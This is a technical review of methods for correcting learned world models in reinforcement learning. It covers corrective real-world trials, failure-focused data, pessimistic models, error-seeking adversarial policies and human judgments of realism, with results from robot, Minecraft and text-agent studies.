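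Hidden causes create a similar conflict. If half the data show an expert who always finds the prize and half show a policy that finds it half the time, the model will predict a prize 75% of the time unless its input indicates who is choosing. Ross and Bagnell's analysis avoids this problem by assuming that the state is fully visible. Recordings of people who remember more than the last few seconds don't meet that condition, so labeling each clip with its source may help.

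The model needs to train on a mix of human recordings and new data from the policy. A hundred hour-long episodes of Minecraft contain 7.2 million steps, only 4% of the combined data. For the policy's steps to make up half of the training data, each would have to appear about 25 times as often as a human one. If researchers trained on the new data alone, the model could forget what it learned from people, so Song and colleagues keep a fixed share of recorded data in every update. The new data should also include the policy's successes, or the model will underestimate the chance of success, the reverse of success bias. *VLAW* (2026), which Chen and colleagues adapted to test WorldSync, adds both successes and failures to its dataset in each round.

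Real trials correct the model only in situations the policy reaches, and retraining the policy changes which situations those are. Once the model's predictions about granite are corrected, the policy may move on to another option the model overrates, which the last round's data don't cover. *Rollback* (2026), a robot-learning method, therefore keeps fine-tuning its world model on real transitions while the policy improves. It gives the example of a block that should topple but stays upright in the model. Expert recordings leave this error uncorrected, and the search for better actions can exploit it and count the result as a success.

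## What a few rounds of real trials have achieved

Abbeel and Ng's theorem allows for trillions of failed policies, so only experiments can show whether three or five rounds of real trials help. The evidence for Minecraft is a few remarks Danijar Hafner made on TalkRL about the corrective rounds his team ran but left out of the Dreamer 4 paper.

Hafner said that after "a pretty small number of rounds" the model became very robust to exploitation and that the team could then use a much weaker KL penalty. The team has published no figures, and Hafner didn't say how many rounds they ran, how long the policy played in each, how far they lowered the penalty or whether the policy found more diamonds.

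The remark about the penalty is the most informative because, if the team could loosen the penalty and the policy still did well in the real game, the model probably had fewer errors for the policy to exploit. But each round also included extra reinforcement learning, which might have helped even in the old model. To separate the two effects, the team would have to give another policy the same extra reinforcement learning in the uncorrected model, and Hafner described no such comparison.

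### Fifty attempts per task

Robot studies do have published figures. In *VLAW*, from February 2026, researchers at Stanford and Tsinghua gave a robot arm five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. They started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. After fine-tuning it on 25 demonstrations of each task, they ran two rounds of the following procedure:

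1. The robot attempts each task 50 times, and the researchers note which attempts succeed.
2. They fine-tune the world model, Ctrl-World, on all the attempts so far. To keep it from overfitting to a few hundred clips, they mix in DROID, the large robot dataset it originally learned from.
3. The policy makes 500 imagined attempts at each task inside the updated model.
4. A vision-language model picks out the imagined successes, and the policy learns to copy these along with the real ones.

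Because the policy copies successful rollouts instead of maximising a predicted reward, it has less opportunity to exploit the model. False successes can still get into its training data. In a sample of 40 clips, the judge labelled 8 of 18 failures as successes when it had to answer yes or no. The researchers therefore kept only clips that the judge gave more than an 80% probability of success.

They also trained a policy on real successes alone, with the same number of real attempts. The table gives average success rates over the five tasks, with 50 test trials per task. The starting policy succeeded 46.0% of the time.

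| What the policy copied | After one round (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes only | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| Real and imagined successes | 74.4 | 86.8 |

Most of the improvement didn't need a world model. Copying the robot's own successes added 29.2 percentage points, and copying successes imagined in the world model added another 11.6. With 250 test trials per policy, that second gain is unlikely to be luck, although another training run might give a different result. One round with the world model worked about as well as two without it, so it saved about one round of robot time.

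It is unclear how much of the 11.6 points came from correcting the model, because the researchers never generated imagined attempts with an uncorrected one. They did compare the two versions' predictions by replaying the recorded commands from 50 real interactions in each. The robot had failed in 20 of these interactions. Ctrl-World predicted success in 11 of the 20 after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations alone, but in only 1 after also training on the policy's own attempts. The corrected version missed slightly more of the 30 real successes, 4 instead of 2.

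A model that shows half of all failures as successes would have added many bad examples to the policy's training data, so the correction probably mattered. But when Chen and colleagues rebuilt the procedure to test WorldSync, they found that correcting Ctrl-World this way doesn't always work.

### What happens when the model stays frozen

*Rollback*, from October 2026, includes the missing comparison. Researchers at the robot maker AgiBot and two universities trained policies for three tasks: pulling blocks from a wooden tower without toppling it, tossing a ball into a bucket, and playing tabletop curling against a person. One robot practised for about eight hours while 48 high-end graphics chips ran the search and the policy training. The world model trained on the robot's latest attempts in short bursts while the robot kept working, rather than in separate rounds.

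The method uses the world model to retry from the same moment, which a real robot can't do. It takes a real attempt, resets the world model to a point partway through, and tries several actions from there. An action's score is the share of its imagined continuations that succeed, divided by the share for the best action tried from that point. In one example with the tower, three actions led to success in 0 of 3, 2 of 2 and 1 of 1 continuations, so their scores were 0, 1 and 1. The policy trains on these scores along with the real attempts and the original demonstrations.

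For the comparison, the researchers stopped updating the world model after its initial training on expert data. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the policy could still learn directly from the robot's new attempts.

| Task | Test trials per version | Success with frozen model (%) | Success with updated model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block extraction | 150 | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| Ball tossing | 90 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
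| Tabletop curling | 135 | 52.6 | 64.4 |

None of the three gaps is conclusive on its own. Across all three, policies trained with an updated model succeeded in 227 of 375 trials, and those trained with a frozen model succeeded in 192 of 375. If the two versions were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in a hundred comparisons. Some of the difference may be indirect, because a better model produces a better policy, whose real attempts provide more useful training data.

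The policies for ball tossing and curling started at 25.6% and 51.1%, so eight hours of training with a frozen model barely improved them. But in block extraction, the frozen version still beat the strongest competing method, which reached 58.7%, so searching for better actions can help even in an uncorrected model.

The updated model also predicted the robot's curling shots more accurately. Over 64 recorded attempts, its average pixel error was 13.0, compared with 19.5 for the frozen model. However, the updated model had trained on those same attempts, so this doesn't show how well it would predict new ones. In one clip, a stone stopped at the centre of the target, but the frozen model then showed it moving to the edge. An error like that changes the score of an imagined shot, and therefore what the policy learns from it.

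With the updated model, the policy became much better than the people who had taught it by controlling the robot remotely, who had succeeded in 16.5% of tosses and 38.9% of curling games. The finished policy also beat people doing the tasks by hand, who managed 31.5% and 58.4%. The human figures are averages over only three people.

### Large gains without correction

A world model can be useful without corrective data. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action policy by reinforcement learning inside a video world model trained on recordings of many robots. They used no KL penalty and had the language model GPT-4o judge whether each imagined attempt succeeded. They tested the policy on AutoEval, a public station that automatically runs other people's policies on real robots.

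On the real robots, the success rate for putting a toy eggplant in a sink rose from 4% to 72%, and for putting it in a basket from 8% to 78%. The rate for opening a drawer rose from 40% to 58%, while the rate for closing one stayed at 62%. The policy improved without new real trials and without a penalty to keep it close to human behaviour. Perhaps the model had few errors that the policy could exploit on these tasks, or the starting policy was so poor at handling the eggplant that even imperfect practice helped.

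Sharma and colleagues also tried alternating between the model and the real robot. They saved about 100 attempts at each of the four tasks from their test runs, fine-tuned the world model on them, and trained the policy again in the updated model. Success at closing the drawer, the only task for which they report a success rate, reached 95%.

In another experiment, they reached 100% on the same task without new trials by giving the uncorrected model the first image of each test scene and letting the policy practise from there. This made the policy worse at other tasks in general, but practice in the right scene was enough for closing the drawer. The 95% is therefore no evidence that correcting the model helped. They also did not try training the policy directly on the 400 saved attempts, as the *VLAW* researchers did.

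### Agents that work in text

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), by a different group from *GroundedDream*, also tested freezing the model outside robotics. It studied language-model agents that do household tasks in a text game, run simulated science experiments, shop on a website and call software tools. The agent drafts an action, and a second language model, the world model, predicts in words what would happen next. The agent keeps or revises its draft, then acts. The real result goes back into the world model's training data.

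Prediction accuracy here means how closely the changes the model expected matched the changes that happened, with 100% being perfect. A world model with 4 billion parameters averaged 44.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 76.0% after training on the agent's own interactions. It reached 85.4% when a copy of the model that could see the real outcome also guided its training. In the text game, freezing the world model after its initial training lowered the score by 26.9% for this model and 29.1% for a larger one.

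The agents also completed more tasks than agents using the best competing method, whose world model stayed fixed. Average success rose from 51.5% to 60.2% with the smaller model and from 69.5% to 72.1% with the larger one. The two methods differ in other ways, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often their agent succeeds when their own world model is fixed. Their agent uses the model to look one step ahead and doesn't practise inside it, so it has fewer chances to learn to exploit the model's errors.

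### Failures made to order

In all these studies, the policy's behaviour determines which real data are collected. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) takes a different approach. Its method, CureWM, starts with a successful demonstration and alters the robot's commands only from a chosen moment onward, such as the grasp. The alterations are of the kinds used in MiraBench, such as a weaker grip, and each is applied at several strengths. The researchers run every altered sequence in a simulator or on a robot to see what happens, then fine-tune an existing world model on the results and the model's original data.

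The altered sequences had to be run to find out which ones failed. Of the 822 altered recordings in the simulated training set, 580 succeeded. Even with the alterations at full strength, only 158 of 336 test sequences failed. This casts doubt on MiraBench's assumption that every altered command fails, though its alterations may be stronger. When Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered sequences as failures without running them, the model underestimated actions that worked and was much worse at telling successes from failures in new examples.

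The simulated tests used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and also a value for a sequence of actions, with higher values for actions more likely to complete the task. The main measure was the average gap

(1/N) Σ [V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻)],

where x is a situation, a⁺ is a sequence of actions that succeeds from there, a⁻ is one that fails, and the sum runs over N such pairs. Before the repair, the model could hardly tell them apart. It gave successes an average value of 0.603 and failures 0.601. CureWM lowered the value of failures to 0.300 and left successes at 0.582, a gap of 0.282.

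After the repair, the share of failures that the model rated above 0.5 fell from about 80% to 30%, although three more training runs gave between 38% and 43%. False alarms also increased, with the share of successful sequences rated at 0.5 or below rising from 31% to 38%. The test used the same kinds of alteration as the training data. When Xu and colleagues left one kind out of training and tested on it, the results were uneven. For tilted wrists, the repair made little difference or made predictions worse.

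On a real robot arm, the task was to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. This time the model was Ctrl-World, which generates video and gives no value. The researchers therefore compared the end of each predicted video with the real endings of a failed run and a successful one:

s(a) = d(prediction, real failure) − d(prediction, real success).

Here d is the distance between compressed images, so a positive score means the prediction looks more like the success. A comparison model trained only on successful demonstrations scored positive on 27 of 30 failures (90%). After CureWM, this fell to 10 of 30 (33%), and to 12 in a second training run.

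Three people who didn't know which model had made each clip also watched predictions for half of these failures. Most of them saw a success in 8 of 15 clips from before the repair and in none from after it. The automatic score had counted 13 and 6, so it overstated the problem but correctly showed an improvement. The repaired model had trained on 145 recordings and the comparison model on 31, so part of the difference could come from more data. But when the researchers gave the comparison model the 24 altered sequences that had succeeded, it still scored every failure in the first test as a success, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the failures.

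Predicting failures better didn't make the robots more successful. On the simulated tasks, average success was 96.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 96.6% with CureWM. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17 after one version of the repair. Cosmos Policy uses the same network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so training it on failed attempts can teach it to repeat them. Nobody has yet run the most important test here, which is to train a policy by imagination inside a model repaired with CureWM.

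### Do a policy's own failures teach the right lesson?

Xu and colleagues also compared their altered demonstrations with a policy's own failures. They ran Cosmos Policy for 8,000 simulated episodes and collected 238 failures, most of them on two of the ten tasks. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 failed altered demonstrations, matching the number from each task across the two sets. Both models also received the same successful recordings and the same amount of training.

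| New failures in training | Failures rated above 0.5 (%) | Average value of failures | Average value of successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| The policy's own | 66.9 | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Altered demonstrations | 46.9 | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's own failures lowered the model's ratings of successes nearly as much as its ratings of failures, so the gap between them hardly grew. With altered demonstrations, the gap was almost nine times as large. Measuring only how often the model overrates failures would have hidden much of this difference.

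The explanation may be the one behind WorldSync's paired runs, which make it costly for a model to ignore the action. Suppose that the same situation appears twice, once with an action that works and once with an action that fails. A model that ignores the action can do no better than give both a one-half chance of success. With the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, that costs at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, for the pair. If the model instead lets the action change its predicted log-odds of success by Δ, the lowest possible loss is

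2 ln(1 + e^(−Δ/2)),

which approaches zero as Δ grows.

CureWM creates such pairs by altering demonstrations, so each altered sequence matches the original up to the change. The policy's failures seldom matched a successful recording in this way. About half of them had a recorded success from the same starting position, but the actions differed from the first step, so the model couldn't learn which difference mattered. The policy's failures also differed from the altered sequences in the kinds of failure they contained and when things went wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore don't claim that matching beginnings explain the whole effect, or that a policy's failures are useless in general.

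The result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that running the policy finds the right data, because this policy had never practised against the world model's predictions. It succeeded in 97% of episodes, and its failures were accidents. The argument for corrective data concerns a policy that fails because it learned from the model's wrong predictions. In Minecraft, the human recordings would often include a success to compare with such a failure, because they show players using the same crafting grid to make pickaxes from materials that work.

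The test also favoured the model trained on altered demonstrations, since it consisted of more demonstrations altered in the same ways. The model trained on the policy's own failures might have done better on new failures by the policy. *VLAW* shows that a policy's attempts can correct a model's success bias, at least when the policy fails often. Its policy started with a 46% success rate, so the first 250 attempts probably included well over 100 failures, mixed with successes at the same tasks. Cosmos Policy, by contrast, failed about once every 34 episodes.

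Still, the comparison points to a risk in collecting failures without comparable successes. Where researchers can reset the scene precisely, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a kitchen, they could repeat a failed attempt up to the decisive moment and then try something else. CureWM has the opposite weakness, because it can only test mistakes that somebody has thought to put on its list. For example, a list of ways to drop a cup would not include trying to make a pickaxe from granite. PROWL tries to avoid this limitation by training a policy to look for the model's errors.

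### The price of learning fully online

For comparison, Dreamer 3 used 100 million steps of play, or about 1,400 hours, and VPT used 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning, or about 22 years.

The gap between 1,400 and 194,000 hours is a poor guide to which method learns faster, because the tasks and starting points differed. Hafner explained on TalkRL that Dreamer 3 saw images of 64 by 64 pixels and had ready-made crafting actions, so it never had to drag items in the inventory with a mouse. VPT used a mouse and keyboard, as Dreamer 4 does. But VPT started with a policy trained on human videos, while Dreamer 3 started untrained.

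Dreamer 4's published agent was trained without any online play, but a few corrective rounds might still take many hours. If each round recorded 1,000 hours of play, as much as Hafner and colleagues used to test each agent, two rounds would take more game time than Dreamer 3's entire training, though only about 1% of VPT's. Five rounds of 100 hours each would take 500 hours.

The robots used far less time. *VLAW* took 500 attempts across five tasks, and *Rollback* used one robot for a working day. But those tasks last seconds, while getting a diamond takes about 20 minutes, and both projects started with policies that could already do part of the job. These figures also leave out the labour of resetting the scene after every attempt.

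Some corrective data take almost no extra work to collect, because researchers have to test their policies anyway. Hafner's team recorded the agent's evaluation runs. Sharma and colleagues saved their attempts from AutoEval, and *VLAW* tested each policy 50 times per task because it was already collecting that many attempts. A team that keeps such recordings should set aside some trials for testing alone, or it will judge the corrected model on attempts already used to train it.

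## Training the model against a policy that hunts its errors

Corrective data come from a policy that pursues reward, so they rarely correct predictions of reward that are too low. A policy rewarded for finding the model's errors would have an incentive to test those predictions too, because it would be rewarded whether a prediction was too high or too low.

In ordinary imagination training, a policy maximises its predicted return and exploits the model's errors as a by-product. An error-seeking policy instead maximises the difference between the model's predictions and reality, and researchers then use its recordings to correct the model. They call this training adversarial, but they also use the word for other arrangements, including the reverse one, in which the model is trained to be unfavourable to the policy.

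In the two-recipe example, the model rates the useless recipe B at 0.95. An ordinary policy chooses B because the model predicts it will produce the tool, while an error-seeking policy chooses B because that prediction is far off. An unfavourable model would lower its prediction for B until the policy went back to recipe A, even if B really worked.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses "adversarial" in yet another sense, for outsiders who tamper with an agent's camera images. That is a security problem, separate from the model's own errors.

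### A model that assumes the worst

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, made the model the adversary. Their method, RAMBO, trains on a fixed dataset and is a form of pessimism. MOPO lowers the reward where its models disagree, whereas RAMBO changes the predicted events. Its model minimises

λĴ(π) − average of ln T̂(s′, r|s, a) over the recorded steps,

where Ĵ(π) is the policy's predicted return and T̂ is the probability that the model gives to the next state and reward. The second term keeps the model accurate on the recordings. The first pushes the predicted return down, but its weight λ is only 0.0003, so it has little effect where there are data. Where there are none, nothing opposes it, and the model drifts towards bad outcomes.

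Training alternates between improving the policy inside the current model and changing the model so that outcomes worse than the policy's value estimate become more likely. In the idealised version, the policy maximises its return in the worst model that still fits the data. If the real environment is among the models that fit, the policy does at least as well in the real environment as in the worst model.

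RAMBO doesn't depend on disagreement within an ensemble. If every network wrongly predicts that granite can be crafted into a pickaxe, RAMBO could in principle train the model to predict that the recipe fails, since no recording shows it succeeding. It would just as readily train the model to predict that an untried shortcut fails, even if the shortcut would really work.

RAMBO scored a total of 826 on twelve datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking robots. An expert scores about 100 on each dataset. The best competing method, MOReL, totalled 773, and RAMBO without the adversarial updates totalled 694. RAMBO did worse than most competitors on the datasets that included expert behaviour. On six maze datasets it totalled 67, compared with 378 for the best model-free method.

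The total score of 826 also depended on some testing in the real simulator. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings per dataset, one of which turned the adversarial updates off, and reported the best result. When they chose the settings from the training run alone, the total was 786.

### Judging a model by its worst gap

RAMBO's model becomes less accurate on purpose. An error-seeking policy serves the opposite aim, a model that no policy can exploit. Christoph Dann, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri state this aim as a formula in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*:

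min over models of max over policies |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|.

For each candidate model, the method finds the policy whose real return J differs most from its predicted return Ĵ. It then chooses the model for which this largest difference is smallest.

World models normally learn by minimising average prediction error, which Dann and colleagues consider the wrong target. A model can be right 99% of the time and still fail at one crucial step, and a policy can learn to visit that step in every rollout. The average also includes errors that don't affect any policy's return. If a television in the background shows static, a small model may use much of its capacity to predict the static and get the robot's movements wrong. A model that ignored the static would generate poor video but could predict every policy's return exactly.

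They also prove that minimizing the usual log-loss can produce a poor compromise. Suppose a model must make the same prediction every round for a coin whose chance of heads is 25% in nine rounds out of ten and 75% in the tenth. Log-loss is lowest for a prediction of 30%, the average chance of heads, which is off by 9 percentage points on average. Predicting 25% every time would be off by only 5 on average. This disadvantage disappears if the true probability never changes, so it matters less in a game with fixed rules, unless the model is too small to tell different situations apart.

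One theorem shows that a model can learn to withstand such policies. In each of T rounds, an adversary picks a policy and the learner picks a model. The learner's loss is the negative log-probability that its model gives to what the policy really encounters, added up along the policy's path with later steps discounted. Let L* be the average loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight, and R_T the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus that model's total. With rewards between 0 and 1,

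average gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × √(½(L* + R_T/T)).

If the learner is no-regret, R_T/T shrinks to zero and only the term with L* remains. Even an L* of 0.01 gives a bound of 70 when γ is 0.99 and the highest possible return is 100. In an environment with randomness, L* stays above zero even for a perfect model, so the bound never reaches zero.

### Turning errors into a reward

The formula requires finding the worst of all possible policies. Dann and colleagues show that an ordinary control problem can replace this search. The environment stays the same, but the reward for taking action a in state s becomes the model's one-step error e(s, a). They measure e by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones.

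The argument follows one policy along its real path. Each one-step error changes the predicted value of what comes next, by at most L times the size of the error, where L limits how sharply value can differ between nearby states. Adding up these changes with discounting gives

max |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γL × max E[e(s₀, a₀) + γe(s₁, a₁) + γ²e(s₂, a₂) + …],

with both maxima over policies. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the policy on the right.

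The paper calls this result a duality, but it proves only that if no policy can collect much error, no policy has a large gap. A policy that collects a lot of error may still have no gap. A model too small to reproduce the television's static would make large errors there, so an error-seeking policy might spend its time watching the television. The practical reward therefore brings back a problem that the original formula avoids. The bound also requires value to change smoothly between states, so it is of little use for crafting, where swapping stone for granite changes the value abruptly.

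Dann and colleagues faced a version of this problem with robots. A policy rewarded only for the model's error might concentrate on the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen over, which no competent policy needs to predict. In their control experiments, they therefore reward the policy equally for the task and for the model's error.

### Small tests of the idea

The first set of experiments used five simulated control tasks, with states of 3 to 23 numbers. The starting data contained few examples of sensitive situations, such as a foot hitting the ground or a joint reaching its limit. After the adversarial method had collected more data, the model's errors in those situations were lower than those of a model trained in the usual way by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive ones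 fell from 0.178 to 0.081.

The ordinary model, however, saw only the biased starting data. The comparison therefore shows that data from neglected situations help, as expected, but it doesn't show that an adversary chooses those data better than a simpler rule would. The method could also query the simulator for the outcome of any action in any state, which isn't possible with a robot.

A second experiment was fairer because both methods collected a million real steps on each of four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with an arm. The adversarial method used the mixed reward, and the other used the task reward alone. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished model. The policies trained in the adversarial method's models came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained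 in the other method's models failed on three.

The gain must come mainly from the choice of data, because the adversarial method's final model was also trained with ordinary log-loss. But the comparison data came from a policy that improved using real rewards, so nothing drew that policy towards the model's errors. The experiment didn't test corrective data like that in *VLAW* or Hafner's extra rounds, which comes from a policy trained in the model. The networks were also tiny, with a few hundred units per layer.

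### A Minecraft policy rewarded for bad predictions

Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, applied error-seeking to a video model with 1.3 billion parameters. They first trained the model on human recordings of one Minecraft task, finding a cave. They then repeated the following steps:

1. A policy plays an episode in the real game. It starts as a copy of OpenAI's VPT policy.
2. The world model sees the beginning of a clip and the actions that follow, and predicts about the next second of video.
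3. The policy receives a reward for the model's prediction error, minus a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of VPT, the human prior policy.
4. A buffer keeps the 256 most informative clips.
5. After every 24 episodes, the model trains on a mixture of half buffer clips and half human recordings. The program then scores every clip in the buffer again.

The buffer ranks clips by two kinds of error. The first is the distance between compressed versions of the predicted and real frames. The second is motion error, which compares how far each pixel moved in the predicted and real video. Motion error rises when the model freezes or lags during a fast turn, even if the scenery it draws is plausible. The ranking also accounts for how each clip's error has changed since the last update, so clips the model has learned to predict drop below those it hasn't.

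A baseline went through the same loop with the same amount of training and the same share of human recordings, but the frozen VPT policy did all the playing. Any difference in results should therefore come from the search for errors, not from fresh data or extra computing.

The table shows errors on 300 human clips from three tasks that neither model had trained on: making a waterfall, building a village house and building an animal pen. The hardest clips are the 10% on which the original model did worst. Motion errors are in pixels.

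| Training data | Frame error, all clips | Motion error, all clips | Frame error, hardest clips | Motion error, hardest clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 0.651 | 28.2 | 0.989 | 37.1 |
| Plus play by frozen policy | 0.645 | 25.6 | 0.917 | 31.6 |
| Plus play by error-seeking policy | 0.629 | 24.6 | 0.903 | 29.4 |

Most of the drop in motion error came from fresh play by the ordinary policy. Searching for errors lowered the error by a further 3.9% overall and 6.9% on the hardest clips. Güzel and colleagues say the advantage widens on harder clips, but for frame error it shrinks from 2.5% to 1.6%.

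The PROWL paper also examined behaviour that the data lacked. It labelled each short clip by how fast the camera turned and which buttons the player held down, for example a fast turn while sprinting forward and sidestepping. The error-seeking policies produced 27 combinations that appeared neither in the human recordings nor in the frozen policy's play. On these, PROWL's frame error was on average 4.5% lower than the baseline's, and its motion error 9.1% lower. The test favours PROWL, since its own policies found the combinations and the baseline, by definition, never trained on them.

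Filling these gaps in how people move is useful, but a granite pickaxe is a different kind of gap. By PROWL's labels, dragging granite onto a crafting grid is ordinary mouse use. The false pickaxe would change only a few pixels, so an error-seeking policy would get much less reward for it than for a burst of fast turning. A policy rewarded for collecting diamonds has a much stronger incentive to find it. The two kinds of policy may therefore find different errors, but nobody has compared them on a large video model.

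### When the policy just spins the camera

Güzel and colleagues trained six versions with different settings. In the version with the weakest KL penalty, a weight of 0.5, the policy learned to jerk the camera around, and late in training its camera moved roughly twice as fast as in the stable versions. This kept the prediction error high, but it produced visual artefacts instead of a better model and contributed none of the 27 new combinations.

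This is reward hacking. Güzel and colleagues say that the model could technically learn such motion, but this would leave less capacity for more useful things. Part of the error may be impossible to remove, because a fast turn reveals terrain that the model has never seen. PROWL compares the model's prediction with the actual terrain, which even a perfect model would often get wrong. The Wasserstein error of Dann and colleagues compares distributions of possible outcomes, so it would be zero for a perfect model, but it is harder to estimate.

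With KL weights of 1.0 and 1.5, the thrashing stopped. Error in the buffer first rose as the policy found harder clips, then fell as the model learned from them. The model trained with the strongest penalty did best on failures found by the other versions' policies, with a motion error 8.9% below the baseline's. In longer videos, the baseline's images after ten seconds were no closer to the real ones than the original model's on a standard measure of visual similarity, while PROWL's error was 6.7% lower.

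Each of the six versions was trained only once, and the main results come from two of them, each used for different tests, so gains of a few per cent could partly reflect a lucky run. PROWL measures only the quality of predictions. Nobody has trained a policy inside the improved model to see whether the policy exploits fewer errors or achieves more in the real game.

### Asking which prediction looks real

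Corrections could also come from people judging the model's predictions. A person who couldn't drive a robot through a maze can still see that, in a model's prediction, it has passed through a wall. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses this ability by showing a judge two predicted transitions and asking which is more realistic. The question must be about realism, because a judge asked which transition was better for the task might prefer the shortcut through the wall.

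If the model gives transitions x and y log-probabilities ℓ(x) and ℓ(y), training treats the probability that the judge prefers x as

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(y) − ℓ(x))).

Fitting this formula to the judge's answers raises the model's probability for the transition the judge preferred. RENEW concentrates its questions on states where the models in an ensemble make different predictions, and it has no policy that seeks out errors.

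The experiments also used a program instead of human judges. It had access to the true rules and picked whichever transition was closer to the right answer. Even with this perfect judge, a model trained from scratch needed about a million answers to learn as much as it could from 1,000 real transitions. At five seconds per answer, a person would need almost 1,400 hours to give that many.

Repairing an existing model took far fewer answers. With 1,600 answers, RENEW raised accuracy on 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, while spreading the questions evenly raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 evenly spread questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. But in two simple tasks with continuous states, spreading the questions evenly worked better than RENEW when the judge compared two predictions at a time.

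RENEW can replace real trials only for errors that the judge recognises. Anybody can see that a cup shouldn't vanish, but the judge has to know Minecraft's recipes to reject a granite pickaxe, and few people could tell from a video whether a half-strength grip would hold an apple. Success bias is especially hard to catch this way, because a false success looks like the many real ones.

Confident errors are also hard to correct, because the model generates both transitions in each pair. If it gives the granite pickaxe a 95% chance, the two samples will differ in only 9.5% of pairs, and at 99.9% in only 0.2%. RENEW discards ties by default, so it learns nothing from two identical pickaxes. If every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake, ensemble disagreement may not even direct questions to granite. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the models' errors but did not train policies in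 the repaired models.

### Whether the contest settles

When two players keep adapting to each other, they may never settle. For example, suppose one player chooses x to lower the product xy while the other chooses y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both adjust at once with a small step size η, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, so x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η². The players circle the solution and slowly move away from it, although with small enough steps their average position stays close to it.

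A world model could cycle in a similar way if it corrects one error but forgets something else, which the policy then exploits. This may be less of a problem for world models because the rules of the real environment don't change, so a model that predicts them all correctly leaves no errors to find. Cycling should therefore occur mostly when the model is too small or forgets what it has learned. PROWL's buffer and its share of human recordings both guard against forgetting.

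Dann and colleagues prove convergence for a version in which the adversary directly chooses how often to sample each state and action, with a penalty for straying from a fixed distribution. If both players use no-regret algorithms, their average choices approach a solution. They say this rules out cycling, but it does so only for the averages, as the xy example shows. The proof also relies on convexity, which holds for the probabilities but not for the weights of a neural network, so it doesn't guarantee that averaging the weights of successive networks will approach a solution.

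The tests on a simulated hopping robot were nevertheless stable, and all the training runs converged. When each sample's weight was capped at three times normal, the final error in sensitive situations was 0.077, compared with 0.119 for a cap of ten and 0.140 for ordinary training. Results also varied less between runs with the tighter cap.

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the policy and the model against each other, as RAMBO does, but replaces the alternating updates with a leader and a follower. The policy leads, and each of its updates accounts for how the model will change in response. Under mild conditions, this converges to a local equilibrium, which may not be the best solution overall.

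### What the search costs in real trials

RAMBO can train without real trials because it doesn't require checking whether the bad outcomes its model predicts are true. An error-seeking policy needs real trials because its reward is the difference between the model's prediction and what really happened. PROWL plays the real game throughout its second phase, and the control experiments used a million real steps per task. Dann and colleagues suggest reweighting a fixed dataset where new trials are impossible, but they didn't test this, and reweighting can't add outcomes that are missing from the dataset.

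A team with few real trials could use them to test a model rather than train it. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches, within a fixed budget, for valid starting states or opening actions that repeatedly make a model's predictions fail. On Push-T and four other setups, a structured search seemed most useful when the starting conditions combined several distinct, interacting features. Standard search methods did about as well in simpler cases.

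On a robot, a policy that seeks out the model's errors may also be more dangerous than one that pursues reward. The model is least accurate about collisions and falls if its recordings contain few of them, so an error-seeking policy would learn to cause them. Abbeel and Ng's project had already lost a helicopter to deliberate exploration. A KL penalty would make such events rarer, but Güzel and colleagues found its strength by trying several weights in Minecraft, where a weight that failed did no physical damage.
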